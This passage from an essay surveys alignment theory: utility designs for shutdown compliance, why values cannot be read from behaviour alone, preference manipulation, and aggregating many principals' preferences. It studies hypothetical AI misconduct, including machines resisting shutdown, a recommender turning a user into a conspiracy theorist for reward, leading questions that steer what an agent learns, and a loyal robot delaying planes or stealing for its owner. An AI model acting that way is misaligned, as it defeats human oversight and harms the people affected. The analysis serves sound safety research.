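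A person's preferences may also be incomplete, meaning that she can't compare some options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if she has to choose between such options, she will look irrational to the machine. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and the machine will treat this as error. That would give it less reason to defer to her, so it should let her answer that she can't compare them.

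### Putting the command first

Designers could also make compliance more important to the machine than anything else. Benavoli and colleagues consider a utility function with one part for whether the machine shuts down and another for how well it does its task. They require that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task not depend on each other. They prove that the machine will then comply with every command only if the value of shutting down depends on the command. Shutdown has to be good when the person orders it and bad when she doesn't, much as with Thorstad's dog.

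The bonus for complying must also be greater than anything the machine could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If it could gain at most 10 on each task, a bonus of 25 is enough when shutdown would interrupt two tasks, but not when it would interrupt three. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every compliant option would be worth infinity, and the machine would have no basis for preferring good work to bad.

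Benavoli and colleagues' solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the machine compares options by compliance first and considers the task only to break ties. They prove that this meets all their requirements for any number of tasks. The machine can be completely wrong about human preferences for the task and still shut down.

But the machine mustn't be wrong about the command or about what counts as complying. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the priority in, because a machine could easily learn it wrong from examples. If the examples left out what the person had ordered, the machine would learn whichever response was more common and then always prefer shutdown or always resist it.

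Strict priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If one plan gives a 99.99 per cent chance of shutting down properly and another gives 99.991 per cent, a machine that puts shutdown first will choose the second, even if it then does its other work much worse. Soares and colleagues warned that a machine told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking it. Benavoli and colleagues see the same difficulty in a rule against killing, which might stop a robot from ever driving a car. They think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and designers can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot stands by to take over from an autopilot.

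In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead gives compliance a large finite weight. The machine's utility is a weighted sum of five terms. From heaviest to lightest, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while truthfulness has a weight of 22 and side effects 21. A weight of 43 on waiting is then enough to outweigh these three terms combined. A machine that acts without approval loses 86, because the waiting term falls from +1 to −1, and it can gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 from truthfulness, side effects and the task.

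Nayebi proves that in one round of the partially observable off-switch game, the best policy for such a machine is always to wait, regardless of what the machine and the person each know or how often she makes mistakes. The result follows almost immediately because the utility function directly rewards waiting. In the File Deletion Game, the machine would lose the benefit of sometimes acting alone, unless it could tell the person which code it had. A household robot with this utility function would ask about every mug and plate.

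The theorem also allows for some error in learning the five terms. The chance of a violation is at most proportional to the largest error in any possible situation. Ordinary machine learning doesn't guarantee a limit on that largest error, and a sign error like Carey's would break the assumption.

The guarantee becomes much weaker over many rounds, because the machine might accept a penalty for disobedience now in return for rewards later. Nayebi's theorem assumes that the safety margins are larger than the most that future rewards could add. As the theorem defines those margins, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so that a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now. The theorem therefore covers only extremely short-sighted machines. Benavoli and colleagues' finite bonus failed for the same reason, since enough future work will outweigh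 any fixed bonus.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible machine and environment, whether the machine will ever violate these rules. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps for violations is feasible.

All these alternatives depend on a definition of shutdown, which is easy to give for a program on one computer but harder for a machine that is constructing a building. Soares and colleagues ask whether such a machine should give up control of its heavy equipment at once, which could injure people nearby, or spend days taking the building apart, which would require part of the machine to stay on.

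## Can people's values be learned from their behaviour?

Russell's answer to his critics depends on a learning rule that gets close to what people want, and under his third principle the rule can use only human behaviour as evidence. But what people do depends on how well they choose as well as on what they want. To infer someone's preferences from her behaviour, a machine has to know what kinds of mistakes she makes.

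### A chess player who might have wanted to lose

Suppose Harriet is playing chess with her young nephew. She could win by taking his queen, but she pushes a pawn and loses. She may have overlooked the queen, or she may have wanted him to win.

The noisily rational model seems to settle the question. Suppose she values the result she wants at 1 and the other at −1, and her reliability, β, is 1. She would then push the pawn about 12 per cent of the time if she wanted to win and about 88 per cent if she wanted to lose. If Robbie started with even odds, it would now conclude that she probably wanted to lose.

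This calculation assumes that β is positive. If β were −1, Harriet would tend to choose whichever move was worse by her own standards, so if she wanted to win, she would push the pawn 88 per cent of the time. The model uses only the product of β and the value of each move, so reversing the sign of both leaves its predictions unchanged. It therefore predicts the same moves in every game whether Harriet wants to lose and plays sensibly or wants to win and plays perversely.

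In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. To prove the result, they need only choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already allows the machine to know what she would do in every situation.

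Asking her doesn't solve this problem either, because her answer is also behaviour. A disappointed player and a kind aunt would both say "I was trying to win", so hearing it wouldn't tell us whether it was true.

The ambiguity that remains after observing a person's behaviour can lead a machine to choose actions that serve that person very poorly. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret (the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved) at least half the largest possible. Some other ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged.

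### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits Harriet's behaviour can be used to generate her moves, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the moves themselves. But three absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program:

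- She wants nothing at all, and just makes these moves.
- She wants to make exactly these moves, and chooses perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly these moves, and fails every time.

These are therefore among the simplest explanations. A sensible explanation and its exact reverse are also nearly the same length, because the reverse needs only two extra minus signs. So Robbie can't use simplicity even to tell whether Harriet wants something or its opposite.

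Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would contain many such details. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long, but only if they already knew the explanation.

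### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Anyone who had watched Harriet let her nephew take back three moves would have a good idea of why she pushed the pawn. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer people's values.

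*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting from an idea in cognitive science, that people make good use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, a chess player who wants to win should blunder mostly in complicated positions or when she is short of time. Deliberately playing badly would take as much calculation as playing well, because she would have to find good moves in order to avoid them, so Robbie can treat it as very unlikely. Robbie should also give more weight to decisions she has thought about for longer.

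Researchers have begun to build learners that account for people's beliefs and limited attention. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that infer both what a person believes and what she wants, and others in which gathering information takes effort. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses people's actions to estimate which parts of a scene they tend to overlook. In its small test problems, standard inverse reinforcement learning sometimes failed to capture the behaviour of people with limited attention. The researchers also tested their method in a driving simulator, using scenarios recorded on real roads.

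A machine might also look at how a person reaches her decisions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. Her action is the same either way, but the computation behind it differs. We could tell which it was by reading the code if Alice were a computer program, but to tell from her brain we would first have to know which patterns of activity represent cards and which represent Bob.

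I think these replies work, but they give up a strong reading of the third principle. All the machine's evidence about a particular person can still come from her behaviour, but designers have to supply the assumptions that make that behaviour evidence of anything. Every learner needs a prior, but a bad prior about the weather leads to bad forecasts, which expose it. A machine that misjudges how far Harriet's behaviour reflects what she wants, and how far it reflects her errors, can still predict everything she does while being wrong about what is good for her.

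Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that limited computation can explain all human error. Many biases may have been efficient in the environments where people evolved, but treating them as efficient now would mean assuming that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, and they don't.

### When the model of human error is wrong

Suppose Harriet sets an alarm to go to the gym and turns it off five mornings in a row. Staying in bed is worth 1 to her. Robbie thinks the gym is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0 to her, and models her as noisily rational with β equal to 1. Someone who valued the gym at 3 would stay in bed 12 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for someone who valued it at 0. After five mornings, Robbie puts the odds at more than 8,000 to 1 that the gym is worth nothing to her.

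But the benefits of exercise come later, and a sleepy person may give them only a tenth of their full weight. Someone who valued the gym at 3 would then act as if it were worth 0.3 and stay in bed 67 per cent of the time. If the learner's model includes this bias, the same five mornings give odds of only 1.6 to 1. A bias pushes in the same direction every time, so it doesn't average out over many choices as random mistakes do, and more data makes a learner with the wrong model more confident in its error.

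*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested reward learning on simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. The experiments used 20 small, randomly generated environments with 64 candidate reward functions, and simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. When the learner treated a biased person's errors as random noise, its estimate of the reward function could end up worse than the one it had before observing any behaviour. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

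They also found that when the learner had the right model, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make a person's values easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so the learner can tell from her behaviour what she wants.

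Learners can also be wrong about what options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will conclude that she values flashy packaging. In the worst case, every other option the robot assumes she had would have scored higher on her true reward function, and the robot becomes confident that she values the opposite of what she does.

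Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can, in the worst case, produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This worst case is unlikely to happen by accident, because their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe. Hong and colleagues also prove that under a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant multiple of the error in the model.

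The researchers also asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the pilots from near-perfect piloting towards an imitation of these people.

This is encouraging for work on models of human behaviour, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one correct reward function if the model were right. Their human experiment also had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad. The results suggest that a roughly correct model gives roughly correct preferences, but a model that reverses both Harriet's preferences and her rationality would fit her behaviour just as well as the correct one.

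Designers could try to change how people choose instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that when people learn about a particular model of preference, their choices fit it more closely. This makes the data easier to interpret, but it may also change what people are reporting.

### Choosing between things that don't compare

Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices make people look irrational. Their proof starts with a person who judges options by two standards and has no fixed way of trading one off against the other. If she has to choose, she decides on the spot how much weight to give each standard, and the weights vary from one occasion to the next.

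Suppose a chatbot's developers show Harriet two replies to someone who wants feedback on a poem. The blunt reply scores 8 for candour and 2 for kindness, and the gentle reply scores 3 and 6. Let $d_1 = 5$ and $d_2 = -4$ be the blunt reply's lead on each standard. If her weight on candour has mean $t$ and standard deviation $\tau$, she chooses the blunt reply with probability

$$P \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

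where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this is $\Phi(0.5/0.9)$, or 71 per cent. She chooses the gentle reply the other 29 per cent of the time.

If she instead chooses between the blunt reply and one that is half a point worse on both standards, the average gap is still 0.5, but she never reverses her choice, because no weighting favours the worse reply. A learner that assumes one scale and a fixed amount of noise can't account for both patterns, and will treat her hesitation between candour and kindness as carelessness.

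Developers who train language models on paired comparisons usually make people pick a winner. The reward model then learns something like Harriet's average trade-off, but not that she was torn. A 71 per cent preference could mean that one reply is slightly better, or that each is much better than the other in a different respect. In the first case the chatbot can just send the better reply, but in the second it should probably ask the poet what kind of feedback would be useful. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current practice is "flawed from the start". This seems too strong for the many comparisons where one answer is plainly better, but it is fair for those that involve a real conflict of values.

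Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that two options are incomparable, and would have the machine learn several utility functions at once. If the person is rational, no other option is better than deferring to her. This is weaker than the original theorem, because deferring and acting may be incomparable. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that such methods only postpone the problem. The machine must eventually act, so it has to weight the utility functions, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. An arbitrary choice may be acceptable when neither option is better, as it often is for people, but a machine that makes millions of such choices could greatly affect which value prevails.

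### Preferences that the machine can change

The assistance game assumes that Harriet's preferences stay the same. In reality they change, and a machine that spends all day with her may be one of the causes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, examine what happens without this assumption.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. Once he has become one, he enjoys the material, and each further exposure is worth +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead, because the total is 0 after two steps and rises by 100 with each step after that. It would do this even without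 a goal of deceiving him, because changing Bob is an effective way to get a high score.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find a problem with each:

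| How the rule scores what happens | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| By her preferences at each moment | The machine gains by making her easier to please |
| By her preferences at the end | It can ignore all her earlier objections |
| By her preferences at the start | It may stop her from changing her mind |
| By the preferences she would have had without the machine | It gives up on helping her to improve them, and may still influence her |
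| By her preferences at each moment, provided that they develop as they would have without the machine | There may be almost nothing it can do |
| By the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the machine is less capable |
| By one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| By requiring that all the preferences she could come to have rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

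Using a person's starting preferences can be cruel, even though it looks safe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A machine that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he comes to hate it.

Stuart Armstrong had described a related problem in 2015, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An agent that will later pursue whatever values it learns has a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose Harriet is equally likely to prefer the beach or the mountains. Robbie can arrange a beach holiday worth 10 to a beach lover, or a mountain holiday worth 4 to a mountain lover, and the wrong holiday is worth nothing. If Robbie asks a neutral question, it learns which she prefers, and she gets 7 on average. If it asks a leading question, she always answers "beach".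 A Robbie that treats this answer as her true preference expects to score 10, so it asks the leading question, but Harriet gets only 5 on average.

A correct Bayesian learner avoids this problem. It takes into account that she would have said "beach" in either case, so it learns nothing from the answer, and the leading question is worth only 5. But this works only if there is a fact about what she wants that the question doesn't change, and if the machine has a correct model of how its questions affect her answers. If the question makes her love the beach, the machine must again choose between serving the preferences she had before the question and the ones she has after it.

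Recent work mostly tries to limit such influence directly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards commercially or politically useful preferences and then appears to be giving them what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out the opposite danger, that a system that holds people to their past preferences will serve them less and less well as they and their society change.

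*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how someone's preferences develop with the system to how they would develop under some baseline, and limiting both the total difference and how fast it grows. These limits would prevent Bob's rapid conversion, but they would also restrict a good teacher or therapist, whose job is to change people. Designers would also have to choose the baseline, which could depend on whether a child would otherwise have learned from advertisements or books.

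### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that these difficulties all arise because researchers treat preferences as basic, when people construct them from reasons and values. A preference only ranks two options. If two people choose the same film, one because it is beautiful and the other because it is short, a machine cannot learn their reasons from those choices, and it will recommend the wrong film to one of them next time. To predict choices that people would endorse, it needs concepts such as beauty, honesty and health. Language models may supply some of these concepts, since they learn from text how people use the words for them.

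They also argue that a single scale can't represent some choices. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may think that neither is better, but also that they aren't equally good. Reward functions that add up a score for each step also can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, because a step that keeps a promise looks like any other unless the machine's description of the present includes the past.

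Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have machines follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For example, a pupil might want a machine tutor to write his essay for him. A machine that followed his current preferences would write it, while one that followed the norms of tutoring would help him write it himself, even if he never came to prefer this. The second machine wouldn't need a complete theory of the pupil's values, and the norms would stay the same when his preferences changed.

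Norms give little guidance for roles that nobody has filled before, and they can be unjust or out of date. A machine would also have to learn how to apply them. What people do and say about honesty leaves some doubt about what it requires, much as Harriet's moves leave doubt about what she wants. The proposal is most convincing for machines with a limited job, where people already know what good work looks like.

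Spizzirri objects that Robbie can be unsure which utility function Harriet has, but not whether she has one, because every possibility it considers is a utility function. If her values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued of human values, then she has no utility function for Robbie to find. Robbie can't discover this by watching her because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, any sequence of actions fits some utility function, such as one that scores exactly what she did as 1 and everything else as 0.

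This is a gap in the standard assistance game, but designers can partly fill it by having Robbie assign some probability to Harriet having several utility functions with no exchange rate between them. Robbie would still have no hypothesis for values that don't take the form of utilities, such as a duty that Harriet accepts whatever the results.

Defenders of preferences can reply that critics attack too crude a version of them, and that what matters is what Harriet would want if she were well informed and had thought about it. If she orders the fish without knowing that it has gone off, she doesn't really want that fish. This handles many cases where people choose badly, and it takes her reasons into account, because they determine what she would want on reflection. But nobody can observe these informed preferences, so Robbie has to predict them from Harriet's actual behaviour, using assumptions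 about which changes of mind would be improvements.

People also have preferences about their preferences. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Her instructions conflict, but she may have a view about which one the assistant should follow. She may also be willing to let evidence change her preferences, but not flattery. A machine that had learned this could use her own standards to distinguish teaching from manipulation.

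Spizzirri replies that these higher preferences are just more values that can also conflict, so the search for a final authority either never ends or stops somewhere arbitrary. I don't find this decisive, because if the search stops where Alice has no further opinion, it stops at a fact about her, and she can leave the remaining conflict unresolved. The more serious problem is that a machine could influence these preferences too. If it persuaded her that she didn't mind being flattered, her higher preferences would then approve of its flattery. Designers would have to decide which of her opinions to trust, and they couldn't settle this by asking her afterwards.

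## Whose values should the machine serve?

So far, Robbie has served only Harriet. Almost anything a capable machine does will also affect other people, whose preferences conflict with hers and with one another's. Designers therefore have to decide how much each person's preferences count, and they can't settle this by observing people more closely.

### One owner or everybody

The simplest rule is loyalty, which means the robot serves its owner and ignores everyone else. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines that Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and has a meeting with the secretary-general at the same time. Her robot, Robbie, solves the problem by causing a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cares about other people, a loyal Robbie won't do this, because she wouldn't want it to. If she doesn't care, nothing in Robbie's objective prevents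 it from delaying planes or stealing money for her.

Making Harriet legally liable for Robbie's thefts gives Robbie a reason to avoid getting caught rather than a reason to avoid stealing. Even a law-abiding Robbie would push in at the checkout and walk past a stranger having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. People leave most legal loopholes alone because they understand the point of the rules or aren't clever enough to find the loopholes, but neither would restrain a loyal machine.

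In his review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson replies that Russell seems to imagine Harriet as the only person with an advanced robot. Hanson argues that if nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and cooperate to discourage it, and smart robot servants would cause no more trouble than smart human ones. This might protect people who own capable robots, but it would give less protection to people who can't afford them.

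At the other extreme, Robbie could count everyone equally. If Harriet came home hungry after missing lunch, Robbie might tell her to make her own dinner because it was leaving to help people in Somalia whose needs were greater. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would never help anyone. Russell suggests that Robbie should have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid, or that society should compensate her for the robot's time.

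Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet's preferences could lead Robbie to steal for her. This is true, but a smaller weight limits the harm. If her preferences count double, Robbie will take something worth 10 to her from a stranger who values it at 15, but not from one who values it at 25. A completely loyal machine would take it from either. Even with partial loyalty, designers would need rules against theft.

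### Adding up what people want

Russell thinks designers should judge a machine's choices by their expected consequences. People build machines to bring about results, so they should prefer machines that bring about results they like. Moral rules are still useful, just as a catalogue of openings helps a chess program play better than it would by working out every move. People's distress at seeing a rule broken also counts as a consequence, but not an infinitely bad one.

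A familiar objection is that such a machine would kill one person and use the organs to save five. Russell answers that this policy would make everyone's life intolerably insecure. But his answer depends on people finding out about the killings, and he warns elsewhere that a machine may act undetectably. Someone who thinks the killing would be wrong even if nobody discovered it is not objecting to its consequences, so a better calculation of consequences will not satisfy them.

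If consequences for different people matter, the machine needs a way to combine them. Earlier utilitarians took it for granted that they should add up everyone's welfare, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave an argument for adding. Applied to a machine, his theorem has these premises:

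1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
2. The machine's preferences on their behalf satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the machine.
4. Everyone, including the machine, assigns the same probabilities to what will happen.

The machine must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

$$W = \sum_i w_i U_i$$

The third premise means that the machine can consider only how well each person expects to do. The first two mean that a coin toss between two options is worth the average of their values, both to each person and to the machine. The machine's score must therefore be linear in people's utilities, which makes it a weighted sum of them. If the machine must also prefer any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

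The theorem is powerful because its premises look mild. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that a machine using any other rule can make a choice that is bad for everyone. But the premises exclude some ordinary ideas of fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob equally need the only dose of a medicine. A machine that gives them equal weight rates giving the dose to Alice the same as tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a chance.

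### The problem of scale

The theorem doesn't give the weights, and they can decide everything. Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that is planning their afternoon:

| | Film | Walk | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Sum with Bob's utilities tripled | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Sum with Alice's utilities tripled | 30 | 24 | 10 |

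The robot chooses the walk, the museum or the film, depending on the scale of Bob's numbers. Tripling those numbers doesn't change Bob's behaviour. With either set, he prefers the museum to the walk, and the walk to a coin toss between the museum and the film. So the robot can't learn from his choices which set is right.

One remedy is to score everyone's best option 10 and everyone's worst 0, but this treats a person who hardly minds what happens as if she cared as much as someone who minds a great deal. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a judge with an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, but the judge still has to compare being Alice on a walk with being Bob in a museum. The philosopher John Broome's view, as Jake Nebel describes it in a comment on the theorem, is that we fix the scale by deciding whose benefit counts for more. A machine would then need people's moral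 judgements before it could add up their scores.

Russell suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and that machines could learn about those scales from behaviour, brain science and common measures such as waiting time. In the example, though, the robot switches from the walk to the museum as soon as Bob's scale is more than 1.5 times Alice's, so modest errors in estimating the scales could matter a lot when people disagree.

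Another problem is the "utility monster" imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who gets so much more out of every resource than other people do that a machine maximising total utility would give him nearly everything. In *How to make AI that works, for us* (BBC Science Focus), Russell adds that even if no such monsters exist, people may pretend to be monsters to get a larger share. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* raises the possibility that AI systems with enormous well-being could become real utility monsters. Russell's machines would ignore such systems because the machines serve only human preferences, but this restriction settles whose interests count and does not answer Nozick's objection.

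### Envy and malice

Some preferences are about other people. Russell represents this by splitting each person's utility into their own well-being, $W$, and a caring factor, $c$, times someone else's:

$$U_A = W_A + c_{AB}\,W_B \qquad\quad U_B = W_B + c_{BA}\,W_A$$

Adding Alice's and Bob's utilities gives $(1 + c_{BA})\,W_A + (1 + c_{AB})\,W_B$, so Alice's well-being counts for more if Bob cares about her. If Bob's caring factor is 0.5 and Alice's is 0, her well-being has a weight of 1.5 and his a weight of 1, so he may end up worse off because he is nicer. Russell notes that Bob wouldn't mind this in the model, and that it seems natural if Alice is his newborn daughter.

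A negative caring factor is more troubling. If three people each had a factor of −0.5 towards Bob, the weight on his well-being would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the machine would try to make him miserable. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences from the sum because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another, and Russell cautiously agrees.

Excluding envy is harder. Suppose Alice also loses $e$ for each unit by which Bob is better off than she is. Her utility becomes

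$$U_A = (1+e)\,W_A + (c-e)\,W_B$$

If $c$ is 0.5 and $e$ is 0.3, this is $1.3\,W_A + 0.2\,W_B$. Someone with no envy and a caring factor of about 0.15 would make the same choices. A machine that deleted envy would have to treat one of them as caring about Bob about three times as much as the other, but it couldn't tell which was which from their choices between levels of well-being. Russell mentions this difficulty, and also worries that envy and pride may be so closely tied to self-esteem that ignoring them would have bad effects.

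### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's fourth premise is unrealistic, and his result changes without it. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob tell a robot how to share a cake before they see the cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

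Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob a utility of 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Both prefer this arrangement, although neither cares about the colour. Maximising a fixed weighting of their utilities would not give both of them an expected 27.

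Critch and Russell characterise all the policies that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative is better for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for another. Such a policy uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for them, and gives person $i$ a weight proportional to

$$w_i \times P_i(\text{what the robot has observed})$$

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, while sharing it scores 20. Small differences compound in a longer game. If Alice assigns a 60 per cent probability to what happens on each of ten days and Bob assigns 40 per cent, she ends up with about 58 times his weight.

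Critch hopes that this will make shared AI systems more attractive, so that rival countries build one together instead of racing. Yet the agreement depends on at least one person being wrong. Whatever the probability of a red cake, the bet produces a total of 30 on average, while sharing produces 40. The loser may also want to back out once the robot has seen the cake. And if poor schooling has given someone false beliefs, the rule will steadily reduce their influence. The theorem describes what people would accept at the start, given their beliefs, and doesn't show that the outcome is fair.

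### Games with several principals

Harriet had good reason to teach Robbie well, because they shared a payoff. When a machine serves several people, each may gain by misleading it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

Suppose a robot chooses the volume of the music by averaging the volumes people choose for themselves. Alice likes 20 and Bob likes 60, so if both are honest, the robot plays at 40. But if Bob plays his own music at 100, the robot plays at 60, as he wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can manipulate a widely used family of learning methods in the same way, and that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration.

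A better averaging rule can't solve this in general. A theorem of Allan Gibbard's implies that for everyone always to have a best strategy regardless of what others do, the outcome must come from a lottery over procedures that either allow only two possible outcomes or let a single person choose. Fickinger and colleagues get around the theorem by making people live with the consequences of their demonstrations. Bob may prefer to be honest if exaggerating means sitting through an evening at volume 100.

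The parameter $\beta$ measures how much a person's own action matters to them relative to the robot's. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. Alice values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she lies and votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. But if she also receives whatever she votes for, with $\beta = 1$, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. This change reduces the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie from a third to a ninth.

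If payoffs for a single choice are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, a $\beta$ above $M$ removes the incentive to lie, because Bob loses at least $\beta$ by lying and gains at most $M$. This works well for a household robot that watches people do chores, but less well for a very powerful machine, because influencing what the machine does could be worth far more to Bob than anything he does himself.

### Principles that people could share

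The approaches so far all treat preferences as the thing to combine. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) whether machines should follow preferences at all. Suppose Harriet tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight to a conference. On Gabriel's distinctions, it could serve:

- her instructions, and book a flight with two overnight stops
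- her intentions, and find a cheap flight that arrives in time
- her revealed preferences, and book the direct flight that she usually pays extra for
- the preferences she would have if she were well informed, and book a train she doesn't know about
- her interests, and suggest that she stay at home and rest
- values, and do what is morally right for everyone the trip affects

Gabriel finds problems with aligning machines with people's instructions, desires or interests. People give harmful instructions, want things that are bad for them and have interests that conflict with other people's. He favours aligning machines with values, but people disagree deeply about morality. Even if somebody found the true moral theory, they couldn't expect everyone else to accept it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who didn't. So he looks for fair principles that people with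 different moral views could endorse for their own reasons.

He considers several ways to find them. People might already agree on some things, such as basic human rights. They might choose principles from behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Or they might combine their views through a democratic procedure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that machines follow negotiated norms is similar.

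Harsanyi's judge, behind a similar veil, chooses the highest average utility, whereas Rawls expected people to protect the worst-off. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues found that people who didn't know their position in a game chose an AI assistant that gave priority to the worst-off player more often than people who did. This is some evidence for Rawls's prediction, though the stakes were small.

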